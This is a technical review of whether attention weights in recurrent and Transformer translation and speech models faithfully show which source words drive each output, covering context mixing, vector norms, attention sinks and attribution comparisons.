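In the reversal task, attention on the aligned symbol fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The symbols are random, so the decoder can't guess one from those before it, the way it might guess "bike" after "is riding a". For nearly every correct answer, information about the aligned symbol must therefore have reached the output with almost no attention on that symbol's position. This is clearer evidence of such an indirect route than any of the translation results.

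It is weaker evidence about how valuable the detour is, because the network already got 84 to 96% of the symbols right without any attention. The reversal result is still impressive, since the model under strong pressure kept 15.7 of the 15.9 points that attention adds. On copying it kept only 8.8 of 15.8 points, but its 92.9% average probably reflects some runs that trained badly. The five runs had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, while the reproduction averaged 99.9% with almost no variation.

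Under strong pressure, the translator lost 40% of attention's benefit, while the network lost almost none of it in reversal. One likely reason is the amount of practice. The artificial training sets had 100,000 sequences and only 1,000 symbols, so the network probably saw each symbol more than a thousand times. Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016), in *Multi30K*, counted 19,397 different German word forms in the 31,014 translated captions, and 11,285 of them occurred only once, which gives a network little chance to learn a roundabout way of producing them.

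### Why the translator's normal figure is so low

Before any pressure to attend less to the aligned source words, the translation model gave them only 20.6% of its attention, compared with 94 to 99% in the artificial tasks. Weak pressure therefore removed about 14 percentage points in translation and about 70 in the artificial tasks, so translation was the less severe test.

The share of attention on aligned source words is also low for translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) also compared attention with fast_align, in recurrent systems for six language directions. It reports a share of 63.2% for English-German and between 59.7% and 65.0% for four other directions, but only 16.0% for German-English. In a plotted example from the German-English system, the attention was consistently one position away from the aligned word, although the translations were good. Nobody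 had discouraged attention to the aligned words, and the paper doesn't explain the result. An ordinary model can evidently learn the same pattern that Pruthi and colleagues induced on purpose, and their own baseline may have had it to some degree.

A model can also spread out its attention for no obvious reason. In an example from *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a model translating from French gives nearly the same weight to "dit" and a full stop when it produces "said".

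Errors by fast_align are another possible cause. In tests reported in *SimAlign* (2020), the program had an error rate of 29% on English-German, counting both wrong and missing links, even after learning from 1.9 million sentence pairs. Poerner, Jalili Sabet and colleagues found in *Aligning Very Small Parallel Corpora Using Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (2018) that its quality depends heavily on the size of the collection. On 50 articles of a human rights declaration, it mostly linked words in the same relative position in the two sentences. If it learned from the 29,000 captions alone, it had far more data than that, but far less than 1.9 million pairs.

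Suppose fast_align wrongly links "rotes" to "shirt" instead of "red". Training then discourages weight on "shirt", so the model can keep its full weight on "red" while the measured mass stays close to zero. Some of the surviving quality could come from such cases, but only if the model can predict the errors, for instance because fast_align links a particular rare word to the wrong partner every time. If the errors were random, the model could not predict in which sentences it could attend to "red" without a penalty, and it could reach a mass of 1.1% only by avoiding "red" almost always. Predictable errors do occur, but measuring how much they matter would require human alignments for these captions.

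The way the average was computed may also lower the figure. With uniform weights, each source position gets 1 divided by the number of positions, so 5.9% corresponds to about 17 positions, but the English captions average only 11.9 words, not counting punctuation. Perhaps target words without any aligned source word were counted as zeros, which would lower the 20.6% as well. The comparison in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* left such words out.

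### Short captions and a weak baseline

Captions are probably easy to translate for a model that has to get its information indirectly, as they were for the models Vashishth and colleagues trained with uniform weights. On news text, a model under strong pressure might well keep less than 60% of the gain, though nobody seems to have measured this.

The ordinary model is also fairly weak. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, trained a recurrent English-German model with attention on the same captions and reached 37.9 BLEU, against 24.4 here. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Snell and colleagues used the validation data and split words into smaller units, which helps with rare German words. But a gap of 13 points is too large to ignore. The experiment can't show whether a better translator would lose more without precise attention,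 because it benefits more from it, or lose less, because it is better at working around its absence.

### Attention that helps only during training

Models trained under the same pressure learned different attention patterns depending on their random starting values. Some put their largest weights one or two positions away from the aligned word, while others put all their attention on the first encoder vector. The second group resembles a model without attention, because the decoder gets the same vector at every step, yet these models performed better than those trained without attention. In preliminary experiments, Pruthi and colleagues found a few models that still outperformed those trained without attention even when attention was switched off at inference. They suggest that attention can help a network learn even if the finished network does not use it. They give no scores for these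 few models, so this evidence is tentative.

Snell and colleagues make the idea plausible. They argue that a network first learns which words translate which, while its attention is still close to uniform, and that attention then moves to the words it has learned to translate. To check this, they trained models with the attention weights fixed at uniform and, for each target word, ranked the encoder vectors by how well the decoder could predict the word from that vector alone. On the captions, the position with the largest weight in an ordinary model was at or near the top of this ranking for 31% of target words, compared with 7% by chance.

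They also found a task that their network could perform but often failed to learn. The network had to copy inputs that each contained the same 40 symbols in a different order. Since all the symbols always occur together, the network cannot learn from their co-occurrence which input symbol goes with which output symbol, and some of the 20 training runs failed. When each input contained 40 symbols drawn from a set of 60, every run succeeded.

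This account also explains why the pressured models are a poor guide to ordinary ones. In normal training, a network that has learned to translate "red" as "rotes" benefits from putting weight on "red", and nothing pushes it to get that information by another route.

No comparable experiment on a Transformer translator seems to have appeared since. The result from recurrent models may not carry over to Transformers, because a Transformer's decoder does not start from a summary of the source, and training would have to shift many attention heads away from the aligned words at once. There may also be less attention on those words to begin with, since Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that the cross-attention of ordinary Transformer translators already falls mainly on uninformative source tokens.

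## How can source information reach the output without showing in the weights?

An attention weight applies to one vector, in one head, at one step of the translation. A model can therefore produce "red" with hardly any visible weight on "rotes" if the content of "rotes" is also in another vector, or if it arrives through another head or at an earlier step. A small weight can also contribute a lot to the output if the vector it multiplies has a large norm. Sometimes the decoder needs nothing from "rotes" because it can guess "red" from the English words it has already produced.

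### Content copied into neighbouring vectors

Through context mixing, each of the encoder's vectors contains content from several words by the time it reaches the decoder. In a recurrent encoder, the forward half carries some of the content of "rotes" into the vector for "Hemd", and the backward half carries some into the vector for "ein". Pruthi and colleagues give this leakage as one reason their models kept working with so little weight on the words they needed.

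In a Transformer, self-attention does the copying. Each layer adds a weighted sum of all the vectors to the vector already at a position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to keep track of this, called attention rollout. They treat each layer as a table of shares, where half of each new vector comes from the attention weights and half from the vector already in place. Multiplying the tables of successive layers gives each original word's share:

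$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_\ell = A_\ell\,\tilde{A}_{\ell-1}$$

Here $W_\ell$ holds the attention weights of layer $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose that each layer makes the new vector for "Hemd" from 5% "ein", 25% "rotes" and 70% "Hemd", while the other two words keep 80% of their own vector and take 10% from each of the others. After two layers, the share of "rotes" in the vector for "Hemd" is

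$$0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.25 = 0.38.$$

If the decoder puts all its weight on "Hemd", the grid shows zero for "rotes", although by this count 38% of what the decoder receives comes from "rotes".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer that chooses between a singular and a plural verb after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". To find out which words mattered, they blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared the resulting ranking of the words with a ranking by attention weight. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, where the vectors have not mixed yet, and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the five layers above it. Using rollout instead of the raw weights raised the correlation in the last layer to 0.71. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as capacities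 of pipes and computes the most that could flow from a word to the output, reached 0.70.

Rollout and flow are not reliable everywhere. On a sentiment classifier, with importance estimated from gradients, they reached correlations of only 0.13 and 0.14, against 0.09 for the raw weights. But we would expect the collapse after the first layer if weights in the upper layers refer to positions whose vectors no longer represent single words.

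Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, a 12-layer Transformer encoder trained to fill in missing words. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each vector responds to each input word. A position's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of this response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The average input had 58 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 10.7% is about six times an equal share. In the last two layers, however, another word had a larger share than the position's own word in 30% of cases.

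Translation encoders appear to mix information across positions less than BERT does. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimated that a word contributes 41% of its own last-layer vector in a six-layer German-English model and just over 47% in a 12-layer model that covers 100 languages. They combined each layer's contributions as rollout does and did not use gradients, so part of the difference from BERT may be due to the method. In both models, more than half of each vector still comes from other positions.

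These shares measure influence, which is different from usable content. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the input word from the last-layer vector at its position. It picked the right word out of the sentence 93% of the time, despite the 10.7% share. Recovering a neighbouring word worked much less well, and got worse with distance and depth. It is therefore reasonable to label a vector with its own word, as attention grids do. When a decoder uses "rotes", the word is usually easier to recover from the vector for "rotes" than from the one for "Hemd".

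Training can make the indirect route work much better. *On Sparsifying Encoder Outputs in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2020) describes a Transformer that learns to delete whole encoder vectors before they reach the decoder, so the decoder can give those positions no weight. Translation and summarization results could remain comparable with 40 to 70% of the vectors deleted. On English-German, the model mostly deleted the vectors of frequent function words, and self-attention rerouted their information to the remaining positions. This is good evidence that context mixing can carry the information a translation needs, at least in a network that has learned to rely on it.

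In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary models that transcribe or translate speech. They compared the cross-attention weights with the measured importance of the encoder's vectors, and then with the importance of the stretches of audio at the same positions. The weights correlated more strongly with the importance of the vectors, by 0.03 to 0.18, so mixing accounts for a fairly modest part of the mismatch between weights and input.

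All three designs have this route, though in a decoder-only model a word's content can spread only to later positions.

### Small weights on long vectors

Attention multiplies each weight by a vector, so a position's contribution depends on both. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O,$$

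where $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head's learned transformations. They measure the contribution by its length, $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. A weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 20 contributes 1.00, while a weight of 0.95 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.95. In a grid of weights, the second position would look 19 times as important as the first, although it contributes slightly less.

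Real vectors seldom differ that much in length. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22% of the mean. In the head with the widest relative spread, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Length will therefore rarely reverse a large difference in weight between two ordinary words. However, rarer words tend to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while weight is almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). A grid thus understates the contribution of rare words, which are mostly content words. Networks can also learn to exploit length. Pruthi and colleagues report that when they blocked the flow of information between words, their models tended to lengthen the vectors of the words that could have little weight.

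Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-English translation Transformer five times with different random starting values. For each target word, they picked the source word with the largest weight or the one with the largest weighted vector, and compared the choice with human alignments of 508 sentence pairs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà later repeated the weight-based test, but ignored weight on the final punctuation mark and on the symbol that ends the source sentence. The table gives alignment error rates for the best layer, where lower is better. The first column pairs the chosen source word with the target word the model is about to write, and the second pairs it with the target word the model has just written.

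| Source word chosen by | Word about to be written | Word just written |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Largest weighted vector | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Largest weight, without the two end tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| fast_align, for comparison | 28.4 | 28.4 |

Taking vector length into account lowers the error by 6.3 points in the first column and 4.8 in the second. But leaving out the two end tokens lowers it more, without measuring any vectors. Most of the benefit of measuring length therefore seems to come from discounting those tokens, whose vectors have almost no length. The table is weaker evidence that ordinary source words with small weights have long vectors that compensate. It also measures agreement with human aligners, and a model may well use source words that no human would align.

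Measuring the vectors' lengths still leaves out their directions. A head passes on only the sum of its weighted vectors, and different weights can give the same sum. In the shirt example, the vectors were (1, 0) for "ein", (0, 3) for "rotes" and (2, 0) for "Hemd". Suppose the sentence also has a full stop with the vector (1, 1). Putting all the weight on the full stop gives (1, 1), and so does giving each of the three words a third. The rest of the network receives the same vector in both cases, although one grid shows 0% on "rotes" and the other shows 33%.

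Brunner and colleagues proved that alternatives of this kind generally exist when the input has at least two more tokens than a head's vectors have entries. The vectors in BERT's heads have 64 entries, so the proof applies to inputs of 66 tokens or more. The proof matters for translating whole documents but usually does not apply to single sentences of ordinary length.

### The recurrent decoder's starting state

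A recurrent decoder also starts from the encoder's final state, which reaches it without any attention weights. The caption translation models that Pruthi and colleagues trained still reached more than half of the usual BLEU score with a single encoder vector and no attention.

A model trained with attention seems to make little use of this route, though. When Moradi and colleagues made the weights uniform for one word, they left the decoder's state intact, yet most content words changed. If the state had contained enough source information to produce words like "bike", far more of them should have stayed the same, unless the unfamiliar context vector disrupted the decoder.

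The state also keeps what attention brought in at earlier steps. The weight that brought in "rotes" may therefore be in the grid's row for "a", so someone who looks only at the row for "red" will miss it.

In a Transformer, decoder self-attention provides the same kind of storage, and Ferrando and colleagues account for this when they trace the influence of source words. At each decoder layer, they add the source content that arrives through cross-attention to the source content already in the target-side vectors from the layer below. One layer's cross-attention weights show only the content that arrives through cross-attention at that layer.

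### Other heads and layers, and weight that adds nothing

A grid of attention weights averaged over heads can also hide a route from the source to the output. If one of the original Transformer's 48 cross-attention heads puts all its weight on "rotes" and the other 47 put none there, the average weight is about 2%, even if that one head supplies everything the decoder needs. Looking at a single head is no more reliable. In an English speech recognizer, Papi and colleagues found that the weights of individual heads in the last layer correlated at 0.32 to 0.52 with the importance of the audio, while the average over the layer's eight heads correlated at 0.59.

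Attention weights also differ between layers. Kobayashi and colleagues show a German-English model that has just output "a" and will next output "student". Its early decoder layers put their weight on "ein", the source of "a", and its later layers put it on "Schüler" (student). Averaging the weights over all layers mixes the two patterns.

The largest weights may also fall on tokens that contribute almost nothing. A head's weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero, even when the head uses little from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that in their German-English Transformer, the end-of-sentence symbol had a value vector of almost zero length, so weight on it had hardly any effect. In one of five training runs, the final punctuation mark served this purpose instead.

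Suppose the end symbol has a weight of 0.90 and a vector of length 0.05, and "rotes" has a weight of 0.08 and a vector of length 1. The end symbol contributes 0.045 and "rotes" contributes 0.08, nearly twice as much with less than a tenth of the weight. The error rate falls when the end tokens are excluded, which suggests that this happens in practice, since the small remaining weights often point to the aligned word.

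The head's total output in this example is also very small, so the decoder's own vector is nearly unchanged when the layer adds the output to it. In almost every layer of the German-English model, Ferrando and colleagues found that the weight on the end symbol correlated highly with the share of the result that came from the decoder's own vector. The source contributes much more at some steps than at others, even though the weights in every row of the grid add up to 1.

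Researchers now call such positions attention sinks, and they occur well beyond translation. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that the vector has to be short. If all the weight falls on one position, no other vector can cancel the one at that position, so the head's output can be zero only if that vector is zero. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), reports small sink vectors in language and vision models, including BERT and LLaMA, but says it is still unclear how training shrinks them.

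However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with short value vectors from sinks with long ones, which can dominate a head's output at many positions. One therefore has to measure a position's value vector before dismissing its large weight as idle. Even a sink with a short value vector can matter, because its key helps determine how much weight is left for other positions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process sound and video along with text, reports that removing the main components of the sinks' keys worsened performance.

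### Guessing from the words already written

Translation models tend to focus their attention on the end tokens when the next word follows largely from the words already generated. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that more than half of the attention fell on the end tokens for 49% of prepositions and 34% of particles, but only 12% of verbs and 7% of numbers. In one sentence, the model predicted "gentlemen" mainly from "ladies", which it had just written.

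A model can guess a word from the preceding English without using the source word. Suppose it writes "bike" after "is riding a", with little weight on "Fahrrad" (bicycle). Replacing "Fahrrad" with "Motorrad" (motorcycle), while keeping the preceding English the same, would show whether it guessed. If the content of "Fahrrad" had reached the decoder by a hidden route, the output should change to "motorcycle". If the model had guessed, it will still write "bike". Changing the attention weights cannot separate the two explanations, because the model could still write "bike" in either case.

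Li and Zhu (2017), in *Learning When to Attend for Neural Machine Translation*, gave a recurrent model an explicit way to skip the source. They began by observing that, in 900 human-translated and manually aligned Chinese-English sentence pairs, 25.3% of the English words did not translate any Chinese word. An ordinary attention mechanism must still spread a total weight of 1 over the Chinese words each time it produces such a word.

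Their model, which they call adaptive attention, adds one more vector for the decoder to attend to. This vector, the sentinel $s_i$, comes from the decoder's own state. It gets a score like any source word and competes with the source words in the same softmax. If its weight is $\beta_i$, the decoder receives

$$c_i^{+} = \beta_i\, s_i + (1-\beta_i)\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the usual context vector. With $\beta_i$ near 1, almost nothing new comes from the source at that step. On three Chinese-English test sets combined, BLEU rose from 35.4 to 36.2. The new model also had 70.6 million parameters instead of 60.6 million, so some of the gain may be due to its size.

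Li and Zhu then listed the words that the model produced with $\beta_i$ at 0.9 or higher. "The" was the most common, with 6,595 cases, and "to", "a", "of" and "that" were also near the top. "States" appeared 347 times, because it usually follows "united" in these texts. By contrast, the Transformers that Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied rarely skipped the source for articles and other determiners (9%). The difference is probably due to the languages, since German has articles and Chinese does not.

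Some words on the list are hard to explain as guesses from the preceding English. The model produced "not" 294 times with hardly any new source information, although the preceding words seldom reveal whether a sentence is negative. The placeholder for rare words, with 4,507 cases, raises the same problem, since something must indicate that a rare word comes next. The sentinel comes from the decoder's state, which starts from an encoding of the source and has received context vectors at every earlier step. A high $\beta_i$ therefore shows only that the model needed little *new* source information for that word. The information behind "not" may well have come from the source a step or two earlier.

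The decoder can also guess a whole output without usable source information, but the result is then no longer a translation. Ferrando and colleagues inserted a placeholder for an unknown word into the partial translation. In some cases, the model then produced fluent English unrelated to the German, and their measurements showed that it was largely ignoring the source sentence.

### What the design of a Transformer rules out

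In an encoder-decoder Transformer, all source information has to pass through cross-attention. Leaving out the feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, a decoder layer computes

$$\tilde{y}_t = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{MHA}(e) + \tilde{y}^{\,s}_t\big).$$

Here $e$ stands for the encoder's vectors, $\mathrm{MHA}(e)$ for the combined output of the layer's cross-attention heads, and $\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t$ for the result of decoder self-attention. $\mathrm{LN}$ is a normalization that rescales the sum. In the first layer, $\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t$ depends only on the target words. If $\mathrm{MHA}(e)$ is zero from the first word on, so does the first layer's output, and the same then holds for each layer above it. However it was trained, the decoder would assign the same probabilities to English words whatever the German sentence was.

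A decoder-only model has no single entry point for source information, so to cut off the source, an experimenter would have to block attention from every later position to every source position in every layer.

In an encoder-decoder Transformer, source information has to pass through the output of cross-attention, but this doesn't restrict the weights. In principle, a model could put all its cross-attention weight on one encoder vector at every step, as long as that vector was long enough to affect the output and encoded the whole sentence. This would recreate the fixed-size bottleneck of the first encoder-decoder networks, and quality would probably suffer on long sentences. The attention grid would show the same single column of ones for every sentence, even though every translation depended entirely on the output of cross-attention.

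## How much of the source's influence do the weights record?

Attention weights record part of the source's influence on a translation. Source words with large weights matter more than words picked at random, but methods that use gradients or remove words find the influential ones more reliably. In speech models, the weights correlate with measured influence at roughly 0.5 to 0.75. Many early studies instead compared the weights with word alignments, but that comparison is weak evidence of what the model used.

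### Agreement with people and agreement with the model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it matches human intuition and faithful if it matches the model's actual decision process. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Comparing attention with word alignments tests plausibility, because the people who link "rotes" to "red" never look at the model. Attributions estimate how much each input word influenced an output, using gradients or changes to the input. Comparing attention with attributions tests faithfulness, so only this comparison bears on whether the model depends on its attention weights.

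The usual measure of agreement with alignments is the alignment error rate, AER. Human annotators mark some links between source and target words as sure and others as merely possible. Write $S$ for the sure links and $P$ for all the links they accept, including the sure ones. To turn attention into a set of links $A$, researchers typically link each target word to the source word with the largest weight. Then

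$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A\cap S| + |A\cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

For "ein rotes Hemd" and its translation "a red shirt", annotators would mark three sure links. If the largest attention weight is on "ein" for "a" but on "Hemd" for both "red" and "shirt", two of the three attention links are right. The error rate is $1 - (2+2)/(3+3) = 0.33$, which researchers often write as 33.

The measure uses only the largest weight at each step, so it treats 0.35 and 0.95 alike. It also works poorly for target words that don't translate any particular source word. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, found that 4.7 to 9.2% of the target words in three test sets had no aligned source word. One example is "as a result of" in a sentence about flight delays, where the Chinese has no matching words. The model must still use some information to produce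 such a phrase, but alignments can't be used to check where that information comes from.

### Nouns, verbs and alignments in recurrent models

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles counted how often the source word aligned with an output word had the largest attention weight. This was true for 72.5 to 78.0% of output words in five language directions, but for only 14.9% in the German-English system, whose attention was consistently one position off. That system still translated well. Its decoder may have depended heavily on the shifted weights despite the low score, because a neighbouring vector also carries some of the aligned word's content.

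Koehn and Knowles also suggested that attention does more than align words. For instance, the decoder might need a verb's subject and object to determine which meaning of the verb to translate.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, examined this with two recurrent German-English systems, one of which used input feeding. With input feeding, each decoder step also receives the previous step's output vector, including attention's contribution to it. On 508 manually aligned sentence pairs, input feeding lowered the alignment error rate from 0.60 to 0.37 and raised BLEU from 23.9 to 27.2. GIZA++, a standard alignment program, had an error rate of 0.31.

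Attention closer to the alignments does not necessarily produce better translations. Input feeding also gives the decoder extra information, which could itself improve translation, and the results differ between kinds of words. For nouns, attention was concentrated and mostly on the aligned word. For verbs, the average mismatch with the alignments was almost twice as large, and attention spread over more of the sentence, although the annotators had linked a verb to only 1.2 source words on average (1.1 for a noun). Yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns. How closely attention followed the alignment had little relation to how well the system predicted verbs, and a stronger relation for nouns.

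Ghader and Monz infer that translating verbs requires attention to other parts of the source. This is plausible, but verbs may also be easier to guess from the English words before them, and attention could then be diffuse because it matters less. Ghader and Monz didn't change any weights, so we can't tell from their correlations which explanation is right.

The 2019 survey *Neural Machine Translation* described attention weights as often erratic and significantly different from traditional alignments. Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, still used agreement with the alignment program fast_align to measure how explainable a model's attention is.

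### Bad alignments can still be informative

Ferrando and Costa-jussà concluded that attention in Transformer translators aligns words badly but largely explains their predictions. Both can be true because, in the layer with the best alignments, 60.6% of the alignment errors were links to the end symbol or the final punctuation mark.

Because the end symbol's vector is close to zero, a large weight on it when the model produces "gentlemen" accurately reflects that the model took little from the source at that step and relied mainly on "ladies" instead, even though linking "gentlemen" to the end symbol is wrong as an alignment. The weight on the end tokens then indicates how much the source contributes, and the remaining weights indicate which source words contribute.

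To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured the influence of the source and of the preceding English separately. They added slight random noise to the vectors of the source words, ran the model repeatedly and recorded how much the probability of the next word varied. Then they did the same with the English words written so far. In one sentence, the model split the name "Burtone" into three pieces. The first piece depended almost entirely on the source, while the later ones also depended on the pieces before them. The word "by" depended mainly on the preceding English, above all on "begin". Words that depended strongly on the preceding English, as "by" did, also had large weights on the end tokens.

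"Largely explain" is still a strong claim for this evidence. The detailed comparison covers one sentence, and the evidence from the whole test set is mostly a count of which parts of speech put their attention on the end tokens. Ferrando and colleagues later found a high correlation, across 1,000 sentences, between the weight on the end symbol and the share of the decoder's own vector. That correlation is partly automatic, because putting more weight on a vector close to zero must shrink what attention adds.

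### Dividing a prediction between the source and the translation so far

The weights in each row of a grid always add up to 1, so they can't measure the source's total influence. To measure it, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. This method takes the score of the word the model predicts, treats it as a total of 1, and passes it backwards through the network until all of it has reached the input words.

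At each unit $j$ of the network, the method divides the unit's relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its value. In the version that Voita and colleagues chose, only positive additions count:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ added to unit $j$, the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, and the formula leaves out a constant term. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and its three inputs added 2, 1 and −1. They receive 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Nothing gets lost along the way, so at every step of the translation

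$$R(\text{source}) + R(\text{translation so far}) = 1.$$

For the first output word, the source's share is 1 by definition, since there is no translation yet. In English-French Transformers, the share then fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply for the symbol that ends the sentence. This fits Moradi and colleagues' finding that the end symbol usually stays the same when the attention weights are changed. Replacing the French words produced so far with words from an unrelated sentence lowered the source's share at every position, even when there was only one word to replace.

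Voita and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of data, from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. Those with more data generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source words. Experiments on models trained with little data, such as the caption translators, may therefore understate how much models trained on more data use the source.

The results are curves averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length, and the researchers give no typical percentage for the source. A companion article, *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, explains that the method can be inaccurate for individual predictions, for example by underestimating small contributions.

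Among all source positions, the end symbol had the largest total influence on the translation. This seems to conflict with the German-English study, in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the symbol's vector contributes almost nothing. Both results may be right, since the language pairs and training data differ. Relevance propagation also passes influence back through the softmax, which may be another reason for the difference. It can therefore attribute influence to a token that draws weight away from other words, even if the token's own vector adds nothing.

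### Damaging the words that each method ranks highest

A more direct check is to damage the source words that a method ranks as important and measure how much worse the translation gets. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2019) does this, mainly for Chinese-English, to compare attention with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients starts with all the source vectors at zero and moves them to their real values in small steps (300 here). At each step it computes the gradient, which is how strongly the output probability responds to a slight change in a word's vector, and it adds up the results. It uses many steps because a single gradient at the real values can be misleadingly small if the output's probability is already close to 1.

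The researchers gave each source word an attention score equal to its largest last-layer cross-attention weight for any target word. They then deleted the top-ranked words, replaced their vectors with zeros, or swapped them for other words of the same part of speech. Changing the five words ranked highest by gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than changing five random words. The attention ranking came second, about 1 point behind the gradient ranking. If that gap also holds at five words, the attention ranking caused roughly three quarters of the gradient ranking's extra BLEU loss. Choosing random content words or the most frequent words lowered BLEU only slightly more than choosing any words at random.

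Attention was much worse than integrated gradients at finding source words that the model had failed to translate fully. Using the top 5% of words from each ranking, attention reached an F1 score of 0.058, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients. This seriously limits the usefulness of attention grids for debugging translations.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the model's behaviour can be reconstructed from the words that a method selects. For each step, they took the method's top-ranked source word and its top-ranked word from the translation so far. They trained a new network, the proxy, to predict the original model's next word from these two words alone. They scored the proxy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates left for the next word. The table gives results for Transformers trained on large datasets, and lower numbers are better.

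| How the words were ranked | German-English, perplexity | German-English, AER | Chinese-English, perplexity | Chinese-English, AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability when the word is blanked out | 5.4 | 34.1 | 7.7 | 32.7 |
| Size of the gradient | 15.1 | 48.1 | 16.5 | 49.3 |
| Attention weight | 17.0 | 48.7 | 27.3 | 42.1 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 197.4 | 73.5 | 263.5 | 79.2 |

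The German-English model had a vocabulary of 22,568 items, so two source words chosen by attention greatly narrow the choice of output word. Blanking out source words one at a time still identifies better words than attention does. On Chinese-English, attention aligns words better than gradient size does, but the words it selects are worse for predicting the model's output.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to attention. The other three methods rank words for a particular output word, so their choice of words can reveal something about that output, whereas the model computes its attention weights before it has an output word. The proxy is also a new network, as in the test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, so it may use information that the original model ignored.

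Li and colleagues also ran an original model with all the unselected words blanked out. On a smaller German-English task, perplexity was almost the same when words were selected by attention (196.9) or gradient size (193.4), but only 54.3 when they were selected by blanking out single words. This test uses the actual model, but on input unlike its training data, which probably explains why all the perplexities are so high.

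### Attention and influence in speech models

In the most detailed comparison of cross-attention with attribution, Papi and colleagues tested three encoder-decoder speech models on recordings of European Parliament debates. The base model has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech to transcribe English. The small and large models have 474 and 878 million parameters and were trained on more than 150,000 hours to transcribe and translate both English and Italian.

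To measure how much each part of the audio mattered for each output word, the researchers divided the spectrogram, a map of the sound's energy by time and frequency, into small regions. They silenced each region with a probability of one half, repeated this 20,000 times, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. This produced a saliency map, which gives each part of the audio an importance score. They made a second map for the encoder's vectors by randomly setting them to zero. The audio maps for the base model took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the same recordings took about three minutes, so attention would be a convenient substitute if it were accurate.

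The base model's best correlation with the audio maps was 0.588, which came from averaging the eight heads in the last layer. The table gives the correlations after averaging over all heads and layers, with their squares in brackets.

| Model and task | Weights and importance of the audio | Weights and importance of the encoder's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Base, English transcription | 0.577 (0.33) | 0.752 (0.57) |
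| Small, English transcription | 0.633 (0.40) | 0.706 (0.50) |
| Large, English transcription | 0.621 (0.39) | 0.718 (0.52) |
| Small, Italian transcription | 0.539 (0.29) | 0.594 (0.35) |
| Large, Italian transcription | 0.544 (0.30) | 0.573 (0.33) |
| Small, English to Italian | 0.549 (0.30) | 0.659 (0.43) |
| Large, English to Italian | 0.551 (0.30) | 0.683 (0.47) |
| Small, Italian to English | 0.485 (0.24) | 0.519 (0.27) |
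| Large, Italian to English | 0.492 (0.24) | 0.633 (0.40) |

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the audio input and 52 to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. They read these percentages directly from correlations, with 0.519 as 52% and 0.752 as 75%, but the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for is the square of the correlation. The weights therefore account for 24 to 40% of the variation in the relevance of the audio input and 27 to 57% for the encoder's output.

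Even the squared correlation isn't a share of relevance. Suppose four stretches of audio have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the relevance, and attention puts all its weight on the first. The correlation is 0.77 and its square is 0.60, but the first stretch has only 40% of the relevance. The title's "half explanation" is therefore best read as "a moderate correlation".

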